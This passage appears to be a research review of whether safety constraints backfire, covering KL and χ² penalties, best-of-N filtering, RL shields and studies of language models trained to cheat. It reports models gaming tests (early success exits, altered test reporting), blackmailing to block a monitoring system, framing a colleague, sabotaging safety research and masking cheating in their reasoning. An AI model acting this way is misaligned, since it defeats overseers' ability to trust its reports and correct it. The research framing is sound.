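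This isn't a case of backfire, because an optimizer with no penalty would produce the highest-scoring answer every time, while one under a strict KL limit can do so only rarely. The limit reduces how often the model exploits an error but not how extreme that error is, so the tail stays uncontrolled. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that a cap on KL would steer training towards rare, extreme exploits. They argue informally that a model that has reached the cap can still raise its reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse so that its exploits can be more extreme.

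They don't claim that training must find such a policy. Many other policies also earn high rewards, and which one emerges depends on how training proceeds. Capping the reward would rule out the extreme case, but it can create other errors. They give the example of a stock-trading program with a capped reward, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### When the errors have light tails

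Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. Some of the increase in score still comes from error, but high scores remain a sign of good answers.

Independence between error and quality matters because errors that average zero at every level of quality can still spoil the result. In a variant they describe, quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad answers, but its errors on answers between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 5, mediocre ones with large positive errors outnumber excellent ones by almost 20,000 to one. Raising the required score further leaves the average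 quality of the answers that pass at about 1 or below, even though excellent answers exist and the reward model scores them without error.

To see which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues used two open models to score 30,000 random strings, and one of them to score 16,000 chatbot answers. The results looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was a poor exploit. The models were small and dated from 2023 or earlier, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

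Later work drops the assumption of independence and still finds that the tail of the error matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail determines whether further optimization is useless for the true goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies cases where the error depends on the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for a higher score keeps improving the goal, even though the score and the goal become less correlated among the highest scores. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur with low values of the goal, so selecting for a high score drives the goal down to its minimum. Unexpectedly, the goal falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. Raising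 the required score tenfold cuts the goal to about a hundredth of its value with one tail setting, and to a thousandth with a lighter tail. The goal does end below its starting point in this example, but because of the optimization itself, not a constraint on it.

A KL limit also depends on the model it is measured against. In practice, this trusted model is often only a prediction of how a trustworthy person would write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL limit can't reliably control an advanced agent in that case. They thought the systems of the time were too weak to show this exact failure, but they found signs of it when they trained a language model.

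### Limits that penalize large ratios

KL and χ² penalties also produce different policies. Let r₀ be the reward score at which an answer's probability stays the same. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of an answer with score r by exp((r − r₀)/β). With the halved version of χ², the multiplier is 1 + (r − r₀)/β, or zero if that is negative. To become a thousand times as likely, an answer has to score 6.9β above r₀ under KL and 999β above it under χ².

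If a reward has a finite standard deviation, a χ² limit of d also prevents its average from rising by more than √d standard deviations. Some heavy-tailed rewards have an infinite standard deviation, so this guarantee fails for them too.

In experiments, χ² and related measures mostly do better. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared χ² and KL penalties in five environments, and χ² was often better at preventing agents from exploiting a flawed reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a language model from exploiting errors in what it learned from people's preferences. The paper replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty by changing one line of a standard training method, and proves that the new method resists such exploitation.

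Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, followed up Kwa's result with Rényi divergences, a family of measures in which order 1 is KL and order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting a divergence of order above 1 bounds the rise in average reward for a wide class of heavy tails. They then trained a small language model on reward scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to make the tail heavier. A stronger reward model, not used in training, judged the answers. With a KL penalty, the judge's scores rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the judge's scores rose and leveled off.

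Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavier artificially because ordinary reward models look light-tailed on ordinary text. In a second experiment, they let the heavy tail arise on its own by training a model to find strings of text fragments, including nonsense, that a reward model overrates. The judge's scores again rose and then fell under KL, but leveled off under orders 2 and 4.

These results show that one penalty works better than another, but they don't show that a KL penalty does harm. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without a KL penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the policy performed much better with the penalty, which is evidence against backfire. The paper then retrained the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it wouldn't overrate unfamiliar answers. With that model, the policy did better without the penalty, even though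 it moved far from the starting model. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a trusted model because we don't know where the reward is wrong, so the penalty is less necessary when the reward is more accurate.

### Best-of-N is a weak limit on distance

A program that samples N answers and returns the best also stays within a limited distance of the original model, because it can't make any answer more than N times as likely. The formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper gives a χ² divergence of at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. At N = 256 that limit is about 127, while the same formula gives a KL divergence of only about 4.5 nats. A long search therefore looks like a moderate change when measured by KL but a very large one when measured by χ².

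Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how this affects answer quality when there is no safety filter. They bound the gap between the answer that best-of-N returns and a good answer by the sum of two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows as √N times the reward model's typical error, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated answer. If the typical error is 0.01, the second part is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000. They prove that the gap does grow this way in some cases. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

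The best N differs from prompt to prompt and the designers usually don't know it, so they can't reliably stop there. Huang and colleagues instead pick one of the sampled answers at random, weighting each as a χ² penalty would. The strength of the penalty then doesn't depend on N, so their guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods, and proposes tuning how strongly the program relies on the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that existing pessimistic methods reject too many good but slightly unusual answers. On the same mathematics problems, its own version kept improving as N increased.

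### A distance limit can't remove what the filter let in

Wachi and colleagues apply the χ² limit to the filtered search. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter. A program that picks an accepted answer at random returns an unsafe one with probability κ. Suppose another program, which also returns only accepted answers, differs from this random choice by a χ² divergence of d. They prove that its probability of returning an unsafe answer differs from κ by at most

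√(d·κ(1 − κ)).

To see why, let w be the factor by which the program multiplies each accepted answer's probability. Under the random choice, w averages 1, and the average of (w − 1)² is d. The program can raise the total probability of unsafe answers only by giving them factors above 1. If they are rare, even a modest rise in their total probability requires large factors, and d grows with the square of those factors.

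If κ is 1% and d is at most 1, the program returns an unsafe answer at most 11% of the time. If d is at most 0.1, the limit falls to 4.1%. These limits hold for any N. An ordinary best-of-N search through 100 answers can have a d of about 49, which raises the limit to 71%, not far above the 63% in the opening example.

At d = 0 the probability is exactly κ. A distance limit prevents the program from concentrating on the filter's mistakes, but it doesn't identify them, so a program that stays close to the accepted answers returns the unsafe ones about as often as they occur. The formula also limits how far the probability can fall below κ. If κ is 10% and d is at most 0.01, the program returns an unsafe answer between 7% and 13% of the time. A limit that strict protects users from a bad reward model, but it also prevents a good one from steering the program towards the safe answers.

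The experiments show both effects. Wachi and colleagues built a program that clips extreme reward scores and then, like Huang's, draws an accepted answer at random with χ² weights. In the simulation with a penalty strength of 1, it returned unsafe answers between 1.5% and 2.4% of the time at every N up to 8,192, and average quality stayed near 0.79. With the penalty cut to 0.02, the unsafe rate at N = 8,192 was 15%, compared with 99.96% for the ordinary search. On the harmful requests, the program stayed closer to the random choice than the ordinary search did with Beaver's scores. But with Skywork's scores, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for the ordinary search, because the limit reduced the influence of a reward model that gave safe answers higher scores.

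Reducing κ itself requires a better filter. Raising the filter's threshold helps only if it removes a larger share of the unsafe answers than of the safe ones. It also leaves more requests without any answer. If the designer responds by sampling more answers per request, the search has more of the filter's remaining mistakes to choose from.

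## Blocking unsafe actions one at a time

Designers can also add a shield, a program that checks each action just before an agent carries it out and replaces it if it could lead to harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build a shield with formal methods, which are techniques for proving that a system obeys its rules.

A shield blocks every action after which a chosen outcome, such as a crash, might become unavoidable. If its model of the world is right, no strategy that uses only the remaining actions leads to that outcome. Shields therefore often reduce the worst outcomes, while other constraints may only shift them elsewhere. A ban on breaking white vases, for example, covers one behavior and leaves blue vases unprotected.

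### How a shield looks ahead

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as an example. The tank holds up to 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 liter flows out, and 1 to 2 liters flow in if a valve is open. After opening or closing the valve, the agent must leave it that way for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy.

The designers write down these safety rules and the model of the flows. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the tank always does the worst thing the model permits. It finds every safe state, meaning one from which the agent can follow the rules forever. The game has 602 states, and most of them are safe. While the agent runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another safe state.

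Opening the valve can add 6 liters before the agent is allowed to close it again, so the shield blocks the agent from opening it when the level is above 93 liters. A simpler check that looked only one second ahead would allow the agent to open it at 97 liters. The level would still be legal a second later, at 99 liters or less, but the agent could no longer prevent an overflow.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the shield can instead adjust the chosen action until it is safe, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

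Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rules, during or after training, however badly it has learned. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

### What the guarantee rests on

The model has to include every event that can happen. If 3 liters a second could flow into the tank, opening the valve at 93 could bring the level to 102. Including events that never happen is safe, but it makes the shield block more actions. In Alshiekh's construction, the program counts any event that the model rules out as a win for the agent, so the shield stops blocking anything once such an event occurs.

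The definition of "unsafe" also has to be correct. In one experiment, the agent steers a submarine in the video game Seaquest. The shield makes the submarine surface before its oxygen runs out and stops it from surfacing too early, but it doesn't protect against enemy attacks because no rule covers them.

Finally, the agent must always have a safe action available. The game calculation establishes this for the tank. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and that every state it reaches through safe actions has at least one safe action available.

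### Experiments with shields built from a model

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a simulated car, the Seaquest submarine, the tank, and robots in two grid worlds. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score. In one grid world, they also trained a robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield, and it never earned as much reward as the shielded robot.

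*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* tested a shield that had to find dangerous objects in camera-like images. An object detector estimated their positions to within a known error, and the shield replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one. The paper compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without this shield:

| Task | Reward without shield | Reward with shield | Unsafe actions without shield | Unsafe actions with shield |
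|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Following a car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Cleaning up messes | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The cleaning task gives the agent an incentive to hit obstacles, because each collision scatters new messes and the agent earns a reward for each one it cleans up. The shield removed that option, although neither agent learned this task well.

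These experiments count violations but don't measure how bad the worst runs were. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Shielded agents performed better on average in their worst 1% of runs than unshielded agents did across all runs, whatever the amount of data. This is strong evidence that a constraint can improve worst-case outcomes, though performance was measured by reward, which doesn't reflect harm alone.

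When outcomes depend partly on chance, a shield may only be able to keep the risk small. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to cross a slippery floor next to lava, using shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Both shielded agents had few accidents and earned high rewards early. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training.

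Some claims for safe learning methods hold up less well. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat earlier studies using the original code. They found that in some of those studies, the safe agents had easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. When they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

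### A person who blocks the agent

For many tasks, a person can recognize danger on sight even though nobody can write down a model of what is dangerous. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every catastrophic action. They then trained a neural network, called the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

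The researchers chose what would count as a catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong blocker even stopped an agent that had been trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

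Blocking gave incomplete protection in Road Runner, where an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment to repeat an easy part of the game. The first blocker worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a way of dying that looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Training had exploited the blocker's mistakes, much as a search for the best answer that passes a learned text filter exploits the filter's mistakes.

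Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the blocker's training labels and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Without oversight, it was 0.005. Even the faulty blocker reduced deaths, so it left the tail uncontrolled but did not backfire.

They also tested a penalty as an alternative to blocking. After the period of human oversight, another agent was free to cause catastrophes but lost points for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the agent never stopped causing them, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could gain.

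The human labor is the main obstacle to wider use. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per decision × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, for a beginner agent that attempted a catastrophe every 166 frames. A person would have to watch much longer if the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes. It would then attempt one only about every 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

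### Taking the shield away

An agent that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the agent receives the ordinary reward for what follows, the agent isn't penalized for choosing that action. Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe choices can then be part of the best policy. Even if the agent is penalized for them, it isn't guaranteed to stop making them, so they say the shield has to stay on after training.

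Hamilton and colleagues measured this dependence by training 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, then testing each agent 100 times, with and without a shield. The shield simulated the result of each action and switched to a backup controller if the action would leave the backup unable to keep the system safe. Some agents also received a small penalty each time the shield stepped in. The table gives success rates for agents trained using PPO.

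| Task | Penalty for triggering the shield | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the worst case, removing the shield cut the success rate from 92% to 34% and the average return from 2.0 to −22.4. Under the scoring rules, a loss that large must come mostly from breaking the speed limit, so these agents were flying dangerously, not just failing to dock. The agents' dependence on the shield varied from one training run to the next, and the penalty made it less likely.

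Agents trained without a shield, but penalized for each violation, learned to dock in two dimensions whether or not a shield was present. If designers plan to remove the shield after training, training with it can therefore be worse than using only a penalty. This comparison is between two constraints, so it doesn't test whether adding a constraint backfires.

A trained agent can also forget what it has learned. Saunders and colleagues left the blocker on after their Pong agent had mastered the game and counted how often the agent still attempted a catastrophe. It made about 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes. The rate fell to three when they stopped further learning, and to zero when they also made the agent always take its most probable action. They concluded that once an agent stops trying an action, it gradually forgets why it should avoid that action. The agent's probability of taking a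 catastrophic action varied over time between one in a billion and 30%.

In extreme cases, the shield overrides most of the agent's actions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. In a version with a fixed waiting time, the shield overrode the agent on 80.6% of steps in the pendulum task.

Depending on a shield does no harm if the shield is never removed, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says that designers may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but that keeping it is especially useful when the policy has no safety guarantee. Given how much the Pong agent's behavior varied, keeping the shield seems wiser for any agent that is still learning.

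### Training an agent to do without its shield

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a method called SAILR for shields that will be removed. It relies on a backup policy, such as braking to a stop. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated risk of ending up in an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy then takes over. Let Q(s, μ) be the risk if the backup policy μ takes over at once. The shield steps in when

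Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where η is a small tolerance. The difference on the left is called an advantage. The backup policy then controls the robot, but the learning algorithm treats the run as having ended with a reward of −1. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid triggering the shield.

SAILR blocks an action based on how much risk it adds, not on how risky the situation already is. Suppose a car is skidding and has a 90% chance of crashing even if the backup policy takes over. A rule that blocked every action with a crash risk above 10% would block them all, while SAILR would block only those that make a crash noticeably more likely than the backup policy would.

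The proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* limits the trained agent's risk without the shield to the backup policy's estimated risk from the starting state, plus

(σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here σ measures errors in the risk estimates, γ is the discount factor and ε is how far the agent falls short of the best policy in training. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 per step can add 0.1 to the total risk.

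Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a small robot rewarded for circling quickly in an area too small for the full circle, and on a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On both, SAILR had far fewer safety violations during training than methods that limit average cost. Once the shield was removed, SAILR performed about as well on the running robot as CPO, one of those methods.

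But one version of the shield, which used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action, failed on the running robot. The robot had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe without the shield. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced robots that stayed safe.

### When no safe action is left

Wagener and colleagues think the simple shield failed because it blocked every action in some states. In such a state, the agent gets the same −1 whatever it does, so it can't learn which action is less dangerous. It may also have earned enough reward on the way there to make up for the penalty. Their proof that the best policy never triggers the shield requires that every state with a blocked action also has an allowed one.

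This is the closest thing to a measured example of an agent with no safe action left, but the researchers inferred the cause without confirming it. They also compared only constrained methods, so we can't tell whether a robot trained without any constraint would have been safer.

The usual remedy is to look further ahead. Alshiekh's shield slows a car long before it reaches a cliff, because it avoids every state from which the car might be unable to stop. Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing only catastrophes that the agent could still prevent at the last moment. They point out that in Pong, by contrast, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames earlier.

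An agent may still end up in a state where it cannot avoid a violation, because of bad luck or someone else's actions. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) explain in *Do No Harm* why ordinary penalties work badly in such states. An algorithm that raises the penalty until violations stop will keep raising it, and learning becomes unstable. Starting every training run in a safe state prevents this, but the agent then gets little practice near unsafe states.

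They instead penalize only the harm that the agent adds compared with a cautious default policy. Suppose a car is sure to hit a barrier, at 10 km/h if it brakes and at 15 km/h if it follows the agent's policy. The agent is penalized for the extra 5 km/h, so it has a reason to make the crash less severe even when a crash is certain. In simulations of a rover and a tractor-trailer, agents trained this way were safer than those trained with other constraints, but the study didn't test shields.

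### When the replacement action does the harm

A shield could also cause an accident. Suppose a delivery robot's shield stops the robot whenever a person steps in front of it, but the shield's model doesn't include trains. If someone steps in front of the robot on a level crossing, the shield stops it on the tracks, where a train could hit it. Such a collision would be backfire, because without the shield the robot might have steered around the person and cleared the crossing.

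None of these experiments measured such a case. Most used simulations with few dangers missing from the shield's model, so they were unlikely to reveal one. The risk comes from how shields choose replacements. Alshiekh's shield may use any action that is safe according to its model if the agent suggests no safe one, and the shield in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* picks such an action at random. Either replacement can be unsafe if the model is wrong. SAILR's guarantee likewise depends on how safe its backup policy is.

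In Hamilton's results for the three-dimensional docking task, agents trained without a penalty had a lower average return with the shield on (−33.3) than with it off (−23.5). Most of that loss must again come from speeding. But the agents also docked slightly more often with the shield on, returns varied widely, and longer runs can collect more speeding penalties. The result is therefore ambiguous and doesn't show that the backup controller made anything more dangerous.

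### Shields that are too cautious

A shield that blocks too much can prevent the agent from doing its job. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shielded robot might get stuck and never finish its task. Saunders and colleagues had to tune their blocker by trial. They could start by blocking almost anything suspicious, then relax the blocker until the agent could learn the game.

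*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train behind a suitable safety filter without taking safety into account and eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind. The proof applies to filters that reliably keep the agent within a known set of safe states. Designers often lack the model of the environment needed to build such a filter, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is one attempt to learn that model.

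Another option is a safety critic, a neural network that predicts future harm from experience. Designers can use it to block actions or, as Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, do, to set a penalty. To avoid underestimating danger, some critics deliberately predict too much harm. If the critic predicts high harm everywhere, however, the agent can't tell which direction is safer. Bethell and colleagues apply the extra caution mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted harm is above average. The table gives average reward followed by average cost on three tasks:

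| Method | Car pressing buttons | Robot arm | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 7.51 / 10.30 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 5.71 / 21.82 |
| Ordinary critic | 2.48 / 4.04 | 1.98 / 3.18 | 3.19 / 0.32 |
| Cautious critic | 6.45 / 6.49 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 4.13 / 2.71 |
| Caution where uncertain | 7.69 / 6.32 | 3.92 / 3.20 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

On the button task, the ordinary critic lost two-thirds of the reward, far more than the deliberately cautious one. The new critic kept all of the reward and still cut harm by almost two-fifths, although the ordinary critic cut harm further. On the running robot, the new critic had the lowest harm but lost a third of the reward. All three critics reduced average harm on these tasks compared with no critic. This is evidence against backfire on average, but average harm doesn't show how bad the worst runs were.

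## Language models told or trained not to misbehave

A shield can block an unsafe action whatever the agent has learned. Developers usually restrain language models in a weaker way, by instructing them not to misbehave or training them to refuse. Both methods depend on the model's own tendencies, which later training can change. If the instructions forbid cheating but cheating earns more reward, training teaches the model to disobey.

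### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding models for passing automatic tests. A model could pass the tests without solving the task in three ways: it could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program with a success signal before the tests ran, or add a file that changed how the testing software reported results.

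The models learned about these tricks either from invented documents added to their earlier training or from the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Once they cheated regularly, they also misbehaved outside programming. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that they reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

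Later work reuses two of the tests. In Monitor Disruption, a model learns that a company is about to introduce a system for detecting misaligned behavior, and it has information it could use as blackmail to stop the introduction. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant whose role will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has a chance to invent a violation.

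### Permission, prohibition and later safety training

The most reliable remedy in the Anthropic study was to permit the cheating. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) introduced this technique. Developers change the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behavior, then leave the request out when people use the model. In one version of the prompt, Anthropic told the model that the training run was partly a search for weaknesses in the tests and asked it to cheat whenever it could. The prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

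*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving models permission to cheat cut their wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, although they still cheated on programming tasks. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train its Claude models. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, which trained models on written examples, requesting the unwanted behavior also reduced how much of it the models learned.

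In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models with a system prompt that described ways to cheat on the tasks and told the models not to use them. Cheating still earned the reward, and all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. Most of them misbehaved more on two tests, Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, than models trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. In the worst run, the model framed the colleague in 27% of trials, but its average misbehavior rate across all the tests was 6.4%. Other runs showed less misbehavior.

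The team also trained one small model six times. Five runs added an ending to the prompt, ranging from a request to cheat to a ban on cheating, and the sixth added nothing. The model learned to cheat in every run, soonest when told to cheat and latest when told not to. Permitting cheating had no clear benefit, and some of the highest rates of misconduct on the two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts.

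None of this shows that the prohibition backfired. Golechha and colleagues' six runs compare a ban with no added instruction under the same reward, but there is only one run for each ending, and the results are too unclear to settle the question. The ban delayed the cheating but didn't prevent it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also applied ordinary safety training to models that had learned to cheat. In this training, a model learns from people's judgments of its answers to chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misconduct then fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misconduct remained on some agentic tests, where the model carries out a task in several steps. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Similarly, in the simulated bank described earlier, one model gave perfectly compliant advice but broke the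 transfer limit once it could move money.

The agentic misconduct also fell, by at least 30%, so this isn't displacement. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) write in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that more varied safety training was one of the study's successful remedies. Agentic misconduct has also appeared in models built for release. Steen, Le and colleagues write that Anthropic found it while assessing its Claude 4 models during training, and that this made clear the company had to improve its safety training.

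### Does breaking one rule teach a model to break others?

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the spread comes from the text a model is first trained on. Cheating and other kinds of misconduct tend to appear together in that text, so the model learns to associate them, and rewarding one strengthens the others. Permission weakens the effect because a model that cheats on request isn't breaking a rule. By the same reasoning, forbidding cheating while rewarding it should be the worst case, since every rewarded cheat is also disobedience.

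Jose and Stastny tested the explanation on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong, and described two cheats in the system prompt without forbidding them. They averaged ten measures of misconduct into one score. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored higher than models trained on a version with the weaknesses fixed, while models that had permission scored about the same as those that never cheated. This supports the Anthropic result, but the rise in misconduct was modest. Without Monitor Disruption, a measure that critics have called unrealistic, the average score rose from 0.265 before training to 0.298 after it.

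They next tried to create an association the model didn't already have. They wrote about 19,000 documents describing cheating models as consequentialist, meaning they judge actions by their results, and trained Llama on them. After the model learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgments much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had that effect alone. This is good evidence that rewarding one behavior can strengthen whatever a model associates with it.

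Breaking an existing association was much harder. Jose and Stastny trained another copy of Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when another model argued against it. But when it learned to cheat, its score without Monitor Disruption rose to 0.432, compared with 0.298 for the model not trained on the documents. With all ten measures included, each of its four runs scored higher than any of the five runs without the documents.

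Training with this safety measure therefore produced a worse result than the same training without it. This isn't quite backfire as defined earlier, because the documents gave permission rather than imposing a constraint. The scores are also averages, so they don't describe the worst behavior. Jose and Stastny suspect that so many documents about cheating strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct. Judged only by the model's stated opinion of cheating, the method would have appeared to work.

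Eshuijs and colleagues object that the Anthropic study used closed models and gave few training details, which makes it hard to reproduce or extend to other models. They trained eleven small open models that had already had safety training to please simulated users. Half the users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking up smoking, so the reward could conflict with the models' earlier safety training.

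Whether larger models resisted this better depended on the task. Larger models exploited such users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when giving advice as a general assistant (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). Training on a reward doesn't have to undo safety training if the model can find safe answers that score just as well. In the therapy task, many larger models earned high rewards with safe answers, for example by being warmer or more personal.

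### Misconduct that ordinary tests miss

Chat tests can also miss misconduct that appears only after a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which makes a model misbehave more widely, and then trained it on 10,000 harmless conversations. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. Earlier research on such models, before any safety training, had found rates of 20% without coding cues and 65% with them. The safety training therefore worked well in both settings, but a tester who didn't know the cue would have missed the remaining misconduct.

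Inoculation prompting can itself create cues that trigger the unwanted behavior. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They excluded one model because the instruction failed to suppress the persona. The other nine almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when given the instruction again.

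The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. This prohibition did backfire, because the same models misbehaved more with it than with no instruction. They seem to have responded to the words the ban shared with the training prompt, not to the ban's meaning. But giving the wrong name does little damage in itself, and the effect on other questions was small. With no system prompt, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but they rose to 13% when the inoculation prompt was present. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, later prompts acted as cues only if they were very close to it.

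These experiments trained models on fixed sets of examples, whereas the Anthropic models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Both differences seem to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they later repeated that prompt with other questions, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. With DeepSeek-V3.1, training on the reasoning as well as the answers cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. No one has yet run the same tests on a model inoculated during full reinforcement learning.

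Penalizing a model's visible reasoning can also make misconduct harder to see, and even a penalty that doesn't target the reasoning may have this effect. Golechha and colleagues observed that a model trained with a KL penalty cheated about as often as one trained without it, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. They saw this in only a few runs and don't claim that the penalty caused it.

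### Instructions that work at the time of use

Strict instructions can work very well when no reward contradicts them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks so that they conflicted with the written description. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the description implies 2. A model can pass such a test only by cheating, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

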